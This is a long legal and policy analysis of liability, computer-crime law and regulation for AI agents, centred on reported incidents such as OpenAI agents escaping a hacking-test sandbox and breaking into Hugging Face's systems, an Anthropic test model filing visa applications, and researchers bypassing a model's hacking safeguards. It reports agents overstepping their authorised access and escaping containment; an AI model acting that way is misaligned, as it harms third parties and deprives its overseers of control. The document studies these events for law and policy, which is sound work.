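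Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026), so the bookkeeping firm could not use that defence. But the law creates no new liability, so the clients must still prove negligence or some other claim. The firm may still argue that the loss was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that the framework developer should bear part of it. Srinivasan objects that the law assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and wants policymakers to require systems that make agents' actions traceable.

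Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position on 25 September 2026 at a Reuters event in Austin. Asked about an OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government portal, he said he would resist describing agents as breaking loose with wills of their own. He claimed that audit trails show the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it." Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) also quotes him comparing agents to a hammer and saying that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

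Ferguson is right that a company can't blame its software, but his comparison to a hammer obscures where the company was at fault, which a victim would have to prove in a civil court. OpenAI told its models to attack a test and they attacked Hugging Face, whereas a hammer can't choose a different target. The fault lay in how OpenAI isolated and supervised the agents. The comparison also suggests that the user is responsible rather than the toolmaker. This fits Ferguson's dissent in 2024, when the FTC penalised Rytr, the developer of a writing tool that could generate fake reviews.

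Ferguson's remarks may affect private claims, although they aren't law and the FTC protects consumers in general rather than deciding who compensates whom. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails in effect sets a federal standard, under which companies will need tamper-proof records of who authorised a task and with what permissions. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. Victims could use whatever such an investigation makes public.

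### Contracts and insurance

Contracts will decide many of these disputes before anyone argues about negligence. The bookkeeping firm's contracts may cap what it owes its clients and what it can recover from the model provider, and the contract with the provider may also require the firm to reimburse it for claims by others. Free frameworks usually come with a licence that disclaims all liability. IMDA's group considered contracts an efficient way to allocate risk in advance, but warned that consumers and others with little bargaining power may end up accepting most of it.

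Contract terms don't bind outsiders. If the lost records included the wages of a client's employees, the cap in the firm's terms would not normally stop those employees from suing, though they would need a claim in tort. The Product Liability Directive also prevents a manufacturer from excluding or limiting its liability to the injured person by contract.

Agents can also make contracts that their deployers never wanted. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in Singapore in 2020, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate after one side's systems failed. The majority asked what the programmer had known or believed when writing the program. Solicitors Journal points out that this was possible because the program followed fixed rules. No programmer decides in advance what price a language-model agent will accept, so a court would have to consider something else, perhaps the deployer's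 instructions to the agent.

Insurance could spread the remaining risk and reward precautions. For the bookkeeping firm, a fair premium before the insurer's costs would be $16,000 without the sandbox and $4,000 with it. The discount would pay for the sandbox six times over. But an insurer can't offer that discount without knowing the probabilities of a loss, and the records needed to estimate them don't exist. Li, an actuary, says agents are hard to price because their audit trails are thin and their behaviour is unpredictable. An insurer would also worry that one faulty update could cause claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

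It is often unclear whether an existing insurance policy covers an agent. In Li's example, an agent working for a claims adjuster sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, which would fall under insurance for professional mistakes. An agent that leaks its own credentials would fall under cyber insurance. Many policies neither include nor exclude such losses, a situation the industry calls silent AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks in this category.

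A policy that doesn't mention AI may favour the policyholder, because courts tend to read unclear wording against the insurer that drafted it. Insurers have begun to respond with exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. If a firm's insurer adopts one, the firm still owes its clients the same damages but must pay them itself. Insurers could instead make cover conditional on safeguards they can check, such as a sandbox or backups on a separate account, so that they don't have to predict how the model will behave.

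## Computer-crime law when nobody intended the intrusion

A company may owe damages for an intrusion that none of its staff wanted. Convicting it of hacking is harder, because American and British law both require proof that someone meant to get into a computer. When an AI agent enters a system nobody told it to enter, a prosecutor will usually be unable to prove that intent.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

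The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Its broadest offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The Act protects practically every computer connected to the internet. A first offender faces up to one year in prison, or up to five if the motive was commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000.

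Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to a person who makes a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. British courts also need a link with the UK, such as an offender or target computer there.

The table applies these elements to the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a hacking test and into another company's systems.

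| What a prosecutor must prove | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| The defendant is a person or a company | OpenAI is a company, but its agents are neither |
| Someone or something gained access | The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| The owner had not consented | Hugging Face had not |
| The access yielded information (US only) | The agents took credentials, internal data and private code |
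| The defendant intended this access | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended it |
| The defendant knew it was unauthorised | OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models a week after it ended |

OpenAI intended its models to break into only the computers in the test, which it was authorised to attack. It did not intend the unauthorised access that occurred. For an offence under the British act, the intended access must itself be unauthorised. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the US Justice Department similarly requires its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

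Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in reports of the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. He is right, but the change also adds criminal intent, which an AI agent does not have. American courts generally hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, so the employee's intent would count as OpenAI's.

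### Recklessness and repeated warnings

Some lawyers think existing law may be enough. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a CFAA offence that includes recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switched off a powerful model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the outside.

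That may be a fair description of what OpenAI did, but the offence applies only to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the prosecutor still has to prove intent to gain access. Damage could also be disputed, because the act defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a file leaves the original intact. Section 3 of the British act has the same limitation, since a person can commit that offence by being reckless about impairing a computer but must know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

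Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 civil case in which a federal court let a claim proceed against the carmaker over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. But Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars. They add that an executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. The order may change which cases prosecutors pursue, but they must still prove every element of the offence set out in the statute.

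Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. Ignorance is a poor excuse in later incidents, but knowing that something may happen is different from intending it, and in 1986 Congress changed the mental state required for the offense of obtaining information from "knowingly" to "intentionally". In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, the model usually went ahead. A company that saw such results and then gave the same model an open connection would be taking an appalling risk, but a jury might still find that it had hoped no intrusion would happen.

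The case would be much stronger if staff saw an agent enter an outside system and left the agent running, because they would be choosing to continue the access. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests its staff did this. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute.

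### The Morris worm

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), he compared the intrusion to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that he said "escaped the lab".

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how poor computer network security was. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and released it on 2 November 1988 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide where it came from. He meant it to spread widely without disrupting the computers. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris feared that programmers would fake a positive result to keep it out, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven when the check found a copy. He badly underestimated how often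 the worm would make this check. Copies piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove he intended to cause harm as well as to gain access. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version put "intentionally" before only the access. The court concluded that Congress had deliberately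 dropped the mental-state requirement for the damage.

Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorisation, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges disagreed, because he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account.

This answers Schneier's question. Morris deliberately released his worm to enter other people's computers and only the damage was accidental, whereas at OpenAI the access itself was accidental. The ruling also contains a good argument for OpenAI's defence, because the Second Circuit relied on a Senate report according to which Congress didn't want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

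Starting an agent can still be like releasing a worm. Someone who tells an agent to get into as many computers as it can has done what Morris did, even if the agent picks the targets and methods. Under the British act, the person need not have a particular computer in mind. A parent who asks an agent to sort the mailbox has done nothing similar, even if the agent breaks into the school's server to check a date. OpenAI's case falls between these two because it asked for break-ins but tried to confine them. If it had knowingly given the agents an open connection and no limits on their targets, the comparison with Morris would be strong.

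Schneier also imagined the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model and thought it would cause an international crisis. He is probably right about the politics, but nobody would have intended that intrusion either. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute responded to a different hypothetical, in which a foreign state did intend to break in. He thought that would probably violate the CFAA.

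### What state authorities have done

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had brought criminal charges by mid-October 2026. State attorneys general have acted instead, mostly under laws that don't require proof that anyone intended a break-in.

Fifteen of them wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 3 August, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told the company to preserve its records of the intrusion, any earlier intrusions and any safety concerns raised by staff. They also cited press reports of warning signs, including disconnected monitoring systems and tests that produced more data than employees could follow. They asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them responsibly. OpenAI had no legal duty to comply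 without a court order.

Alabama, one of the fifteen, went further on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI had until 14 September to hand over material including the names of anyone who had raised concerns before the incident. Consumer law avoids the need to prove intent to break in, but it fits the case awkwardly because OpenAI did not harm Hugging Face by selling it anything.

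California opened an investigation in September and then served its own subpoena. Around the same time, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state's AI safety law had not required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. According to KQED, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety tests of this kind.

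On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). Bonta also accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reported a further allegation that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. No court has tested these claims yet. If true, they would support a finding of carelessness or recklessness, but they wouldn't show that anybody intended the intrusion.

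### An offence of releasing a dangerous system

In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can do real-world cyber harm should be a crime. A negligence offence would reach further than a recklessness offence because it would also cover companies that should have known of the risk but didn't.

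Congress has filled a similar gap before. Mark Rasch, a government lawyer in the Morris case, explained in a National Academies publication that the law at the time depended on access, so a person allowed to use a public bulletin board could upload a virus to it and perhaps commit no federal crime. In 1994 Congress made it a crime to knowingly transmit a harmful program, with a lesser offence for doing so recklessly, and it rewrote these provisions in 1996. Even the lesser offence would probably not have covered OpenAI, which didn't knowingly transmit anything to Hugging Face. A new offence would have to cover the decision to run the agent.

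Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced a bill that would do this. As Mills describes it, operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do, which is a negligence standard. The rule for operators needs better drafting because recklessness is a state of mind, and a court would have to decide whose state of mind to assess.

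Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, would prohibit companies from offering certain chatbots while knowing of or recklessly disregarding specified risks to children, according to Covington (2026). A Senate committee passed it unanimously in April 2026. The bill shows that legislators are willing to attach criminal penalties to releasing an AI system, although a chatbot's conversations with children are easier to specify than everything an agent might do with a shell.

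OpenAI would face a serious risk of liability under a recklessness offence, based on facts it has already disclosed. Staff dismissed one alarm, and the company resumed testing soon after another. Reading a warning and dismissing it is evidence of recklessness, while overlooking it would be evidence of negligence at most. OpenAI could reply that it believed its sandbox would hold.

The objections are strongest against a negligence offence. The contributors to a framework like OpenClaw don't control who runs it or with what permissions. Under section 3A of the British act, supplying a program is a crime if the supplier believes it is likely to be used in a computer-misuse offence, but not if the supplier merely should have known. Victims can't sue under the CFAA for negligent software design, but if Congress added a negligence offence to the act, an open-source author could go to prison for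 that same negligence.

Security researchers sometimes have to run dangerous models to learn what the models can do, and they worry that an offence based on awareness of risk could discourage such testing, as negligence claims can. Courts can partly correct that effect by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments as a defence against a charge of recklessness, but the same record could be evidence that a company understood the danger and went ahead.

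Current law may already suit defenders badly. Mishcon de Reya warns that an organisation that takes security measures beyond its own systems could break laws written for criminals. An organisation that traces an attack by entering someone else's computer without consent intends the intrusion, whereas OpenAI did not.

The threat of prosecution could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions themselves and might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not told them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident* cites the Morris worm in support of a more lenient approach, arguing that an accident at home helped the country prepare for malicious attacks. It even welcomes such incidents. That position is easier to accept for a worm that mostly wasted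 people's time than for an agent that might reach a hospital. The country also learned from the worm even though Morris was prosecuted.

A narrow offence would answer most of these objections. It could apply only to whoever runs an agent, require both an actual intrusion and awareness of a serious risk, and reduce the penalty for prompt disclosure. Publishing code alone would not be an offence, nor would an honest mistake by a household user who trusted the default settings. The offence would not cover careless companies that never noticed the danger, but they could still face fines and claims for damages.

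### Prison for individuals

In October, Mawson reported calls for jail time. The argument is that a rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

The CFAA already covers individuals, but each defendant must have the required intent. Intent was simple to assess with Morris, who wrote the worm and released it himself. At OpenAI, different people may have set up the network, dismissed the alarm and decided how quickly to resume testing. In its complaint, California blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but a culture cannot be a criminal defendant. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Alabama put Altman's name in the title of its announcement, but it is investigating under consumer law, which is very different from charging him with a crime.

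American law sometimes punishes executives who intended no harm. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem and failed to. His fine was $250. Courts have mostly confined this rule to laws that protect public health, such as those on food and drugs. The case for convicting without intent is much weaker when the penalty is years in prison.

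If legislators extend personal liability to cover the actions of AI agents, they should aim it at people with the power to stop a test and the budget to make it safe. Otherwise, prosecutors may find it easiest to charge the on-call engineer, whose decision is in the logs. An executive who read the warnings and ordered the test to continue would be a much better defendant, but proving the executive did this would require the internal records that California accuses OpenAI of withholding.

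## Forms of restriction, from guidance to prohibition

A restriction limits in advance who may run an agent, what it may access or how its makers may build it, whereas damages and prosecutions come after an agent has done harm. People who want agents restricted can mean anything from official advice to an order that takes a model out of use worldwide.

| Measure | What it does | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
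| Guidance | Advises without binding anyone | British regulators' tips for choosing an agent |
| Duty to disclose | Makes companies report incidents | The White House demand of October 2026 |
| Enforcement of existing law | Applies general duties to agents | British consumer and financial law |
| Security conditions | Sets requirements a product must meet before sale | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
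| Ban for some users | Forbids use by certain people or in certain places | China's limits on OpenClaw in state bodies and banks |
| Power to halt | Stops a system already in use | The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models |

Guidance is the mildest form of restriction. British regulators advise people to start an agent in its most limited mode and to check whether a permission covers one task or continues indefinitely. Singapore has published guidance for organisations, and NIST, the American standards institute, is working on voluntary standards. The advice is sound, but it may never be read by the people who need it most.

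### Duties to disclose

On 9 October 2026, the White House told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement by the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that includes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. A day before the announcement, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model in testing had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, none of which the department processed.

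The officials called disclosure "not optional" and described it as a national security obligation. They mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, but they didn't name a penalty or a statute. A company that kept quiet would risk angering the government, which matters a good deal if it needs the government's goodwill, but it is hard to say what law it would have broken.

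The administration had previously relied on voluntary arrangements. A month earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration's new framework for advanced models had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. The intrusion at Hugging Face was such an incident.

Officials have since discussed national standards for reporting AI-powered cyberattacks, at a 12 November meeting described in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). They also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A company that reports an incident gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, so some protection may be necessary. An existing law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

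A duty to disclose incidents doesn't stop any agent from running, but liability depends on it, because victims can't sue over an intrusion they never hear about. Disclosure would be more useful if companies also had to report how many agents they ran and what access those agents had, so that someone could calculate incident rates.

### Existing law applied to agents

British regulators have started from laws that predate such agents. The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how those laws apply to personal AI agents. The DRCF is a forum of four regulators: the CMA for competition and consumer protection, the FCA for finance, the ICO for data protection and Ofcom for communications.

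On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that bring agents to market (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators." Loosemore adds that, as far as he knows, nobody senior in government has published a position on how agents may use public services on a citizen's behalf.

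Eight days later, Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. The CMA (2026) had talked with Meta for several weeks, and Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. In the CMA's view, a supplier must explain what it means to give an agent more access or autonomy, and must let people control both easily. The terms must also not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had a strong reason to cooperate, because the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

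Consumer law mainly protects the person who signs up for the agent. Fair terms would not have helped the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list to somebody else's agent, because that customer never dealt with the agent's supplier. Data-protection law covers anyone whose personal data an organisation handles, but it largely exempts people who use data for purely household purposes.

Financial law has more force because it makes some activities illegal without permission. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers banks, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a company whose agent gives financial advice, arranges credit or makes payments may need authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA has said it will use its powers against unauthorised services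 if necessary. Senior managers in an authorised firm remain responsible for an agent even if an outside supplier built it, and the firm must show that it understands how autonomous the agent is.

A product can also become subject to regulation after its launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information and later gains new functions. With an agent framework, users may add the function themselves by downloading a payment skill that a stranger wrote. It isn't clear who would then need authorisation.

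The FCA has also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls. Refusing such payments could be one of the more effective restrictions, because if banks did so, they would limit every agent, including free ones whose developers no financial regulator supervises.

### Security conditions on products

Two European Union laws set requirements for AI products or software before sale, but legislators drafted neither with today's agents in mind.

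The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, suits agents with broad system access better. It requires manufacturers to ship products with secure default settings, limit the ways attackers can get in and supply security updates. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, which would be hard to defend as a secure setting. These requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Authorities will then be able to order a product off the market or fine its manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

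One part of the act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the problem. The EU therefore legally requires disclosure in these cases, which the White House statement did not do.

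The act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A non-profit that supports open-source software for commercial use, as the OpenClaw Foundation probably does, has only light duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, who can't fine it. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would have to meet the full requirements. The act generally doesn't cover an agent that runs entirely on a provider's servers, with nothing for the user to install.

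Manufacturers also may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the EU defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. OpenClaw's developers use a narrower definition, under which most prompt injections don't count as vulnerabilities in the software. Read literally, the EU's rule could keep every agent that reads emails from strangers off the market, because no developer can fully prevent prompt injection. But the act ties the requirement to an assessment of the product's risks, so the authorities may accept a product if its manufacturer has limited what the agent can do when a prompt injection succeeds.

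The AI Act, by contrast, sorts systems mainly by their purpose. It treats software for recruitment, credit scoring and similar decisions as high-risk, and requires risk management, logs and human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. An agent that ranks job applicants will be high-risk even if it can't open any other file, while an agent meant only to sort mail won't be, even if it has administrator rights and an open network connection.

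The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including by ordering a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. This power applies only to models, so a regulator who objected to a framework's default settings would need to use the Cyber Resilience Act.

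A draft American bill comes closer to regulating access itself. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), under the AI AGENT Act an agent that can use someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary must legally put another person's interests first. The bill is also meant to help agent start-ups compete with the largest technology companies, so it could increase the number of agents with access to people's accounts while holding them to stricter duties.

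### Bans for some users

In March 2026, Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. At about the same time, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, and the city of Wuxi were planning subsidies for businesses that build on the software.

These policies are compatible because an agent on a bank's office computer can reach many people's money and records, while a start-up mostly risks its own data. The state can also easily enforce the ban because it controls the workplaces concerned. The ban protects those institutions from agents run by their own staff, but an agent on a private laptop can still attack a bank from outside.

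A ban on certain users also works only if someone can identify them. An employer can check what its staff have installed, but a company that serves a model over the internet often can't tell who is using it. For this reason, an American ban on foreign users became a worldwide shutdown in June 2026.

### Powers to halt a system

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the company received an order to suspend access to it and to Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within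 hours, according to a letter from five senators published by the US Senate (2026).

The government cited national security as its reason. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials put no details in writing and described only one way of bypassing the model's safeguards against hacking. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) links the government's concern to a report by Amazon, whose researchers claimed they had bypassed those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

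The order relied on export control powers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the country, which is why the order applied to Anthropic's own staff.

On 26 June, the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter telling Anthropic it no longer needed a licence. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It had also trained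 a filter that blocks the reported workaround more than 99% of the time. The two sides negotiated in private.

The senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real but objected to how the administration had handled them. They asked for public criteria, notice and a right of appeal for the companies affected, and a law to govern such decisions. Anthropic takes a similar position. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

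The order also caused problems for people outside the dispute. The National Security Agency lost access to the version of Mythos it was using. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that urgently needed to test their own systems. The senators noted that shares in a Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the suspension. The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) reported that a European Commission spokesman said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty.

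The order cut off any agent running on Fable 5, whether the agent could reach one mailbox or all of a company's servers. Agents on Claude Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover, could keep running with all their permissions. None of the known grounds for the order concerned how much access agents have.

Governments can also get a developer to limit a release without ordering it to. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed to start with selected partners. Less than two weeks later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own tests, and some of them were running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Limiting a model's release does not restrict how its developer uses it internally.

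Members of the House of Lords want Britain to have a standing power to halt AI, which they describe as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 3 September 2026). The June order shows that a provider can shut down a model within hours if it runs the model on its own servers. Nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and OpenClaw agents can run on such models.

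The usefulness of a power to halt agents also depends on how fast they act. It might have cut short the three-day intrusion at Hugging Face, if anyone had known whose agents they were, but it would not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

Liability might provide the same protection as these measures at a lower cost. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

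Liability works well when the people running an activity understand it better than a regulator does. A bookkeeping firm knows which folders its agent needs, while a regulator's single rule on folder access would be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. But Shavell acknowledged that a regulator may know more when understanding a risk takes expertise or expensive research. A household user, for example, won't learn about prompt injection just because a court might one day award damages.

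The prospect of a lawsuit also has to be realistic. In the bookkeeping example, a $2,000 sandbox reduces expected losses by $12,000 a year, so a firm that expects to pay for every loss will buy it. But if the firm expects to pay for only one loss in ten, because clients don't notice or can't prove the cause, the sandbox saves it just $1,200 and it won't. The sandbox is worth buying only if the firm has to compensate more than one loss in six. The share of losses compensated is often lower than that when agents cause the harm, since the harm may be too small to sue over or the victims may never find out whose agent it was.

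Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation because courts need to deal only with the deployers who cause harm, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless deployers alike. Shavell thought that these lower costs and the deployer's better knowledge generally favour liability, while the risk that a wrongdoer can't pay or won't be sued favours regulation.

### The firm that cannot pay

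A court can't collect more than the defendant has. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has assets of only $50,000 and no insurance, and its agent could still cause a loss of $400,000. The sandbox lowers the yearly chance of that loss from 4% to 1%. Under strict liability, the firm compares these costs:

- Without the sandbox, it expects to pay 4% of $50,000, or $2,000 a year.
- With the sandbox, it expects to pay 1% of $50,000, or $500 a year.

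The sandbox would cost the firm $2,000 but save it only $1,500 in liability, so the firm doesn't buy it. Its clients would have received the other $10,500 of the $12,000 reduction in expected losses. Any firm with less than about $67,000 would make the same choice, even if every victim sued and won.

Under a negligence rule, the incentive is slightly stronger because a firm that buys the sandbox owes nothing after an accident. The sandbox then saves the firm the full $2,000, which is what it costs. A firm with $40,000 would save only $1,600, so it still would not buy the sandbox.

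A rule that requires the sandbox can succeed here because the regulator can fine a firm before any accident, and the firm can afford the fine. The threat of a $400,000 judgment does not change the firm's decision because the firm could never pay most of it. If inspectors visit one firm in twenty each year and fine those without a sandbox $12,000, each firm without one expects to pay $600 a year in fines. Avoiding those fines, together with $1,500 in liability, makes the sandbox worth buying.

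Compulsory insurance is an alternative. The premium would have to cover the full $400,000, so the firm would face the same costs as a richer firm under strict liability and would probably give up the agent. But insurers don't yet have the records to set such a premium.

### A hobbyist, a bank and a laboratory

Shavell's factors point to different measures for different deployers.

| | Hobbyist | Bank | AI laboratory |
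|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk? | Often not | Mostly | Better than anyone |
| Could pay? | Only for small losses | For most losses | For most losses, but not a catastrophe |
| Would be sued? | Rarely | Probably | Only if someone traces the harm |
| Cost of supervision | High, because there are so many | Low, because supervisors are already there | Low, because there are few |

Liability does little to make hobbyists careful, but supervising them would be wasteful. Suppose a million hobbyists run agents, and licensing each one costs $25 a year and prevents an average of $5 of harm. Licensing would then cost five times what it saves. A safer default that costs $500,000 to build would come to 50 cents per hobbyist, plus some inconvenience, so it makes more sense to require agent frameworks to include one. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes this kind of rule on commercial products but largely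 exempts free ones, which many hobbyists use.

For a bank, liability already works fairly well, because its customers keep records and complain, and it has the money to compensate them. Regulating it also takes little extra work. The FCA already supervises it and can ask about its agents, so a separate licence for them would add little. The main weakness of relying on liability is that many banks may use the same model, so one fault could cause losses at all of them at once, and no single bank's precautions take that total into account.

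Shavell concluded that society should often use both regulation and liability, and that following the rules shouldn't automatically protect a company from a lawsuit. A bank whose agent meets every FCA expectation may still know of a danger that the regulator doesn't, and the threat of damages gives the bank a reason to address it.

An AI laboratory's knowledge of its own models and ability to pay for the damage from an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face are reasons to rely on liability, but nobody will sue over an intrusion that the victims never noticed and the laboratory kept secret. An enforceable duty to disclose intrusions, in internal tests as well as released products, would fix this and cost little to administer for a handful of companies.

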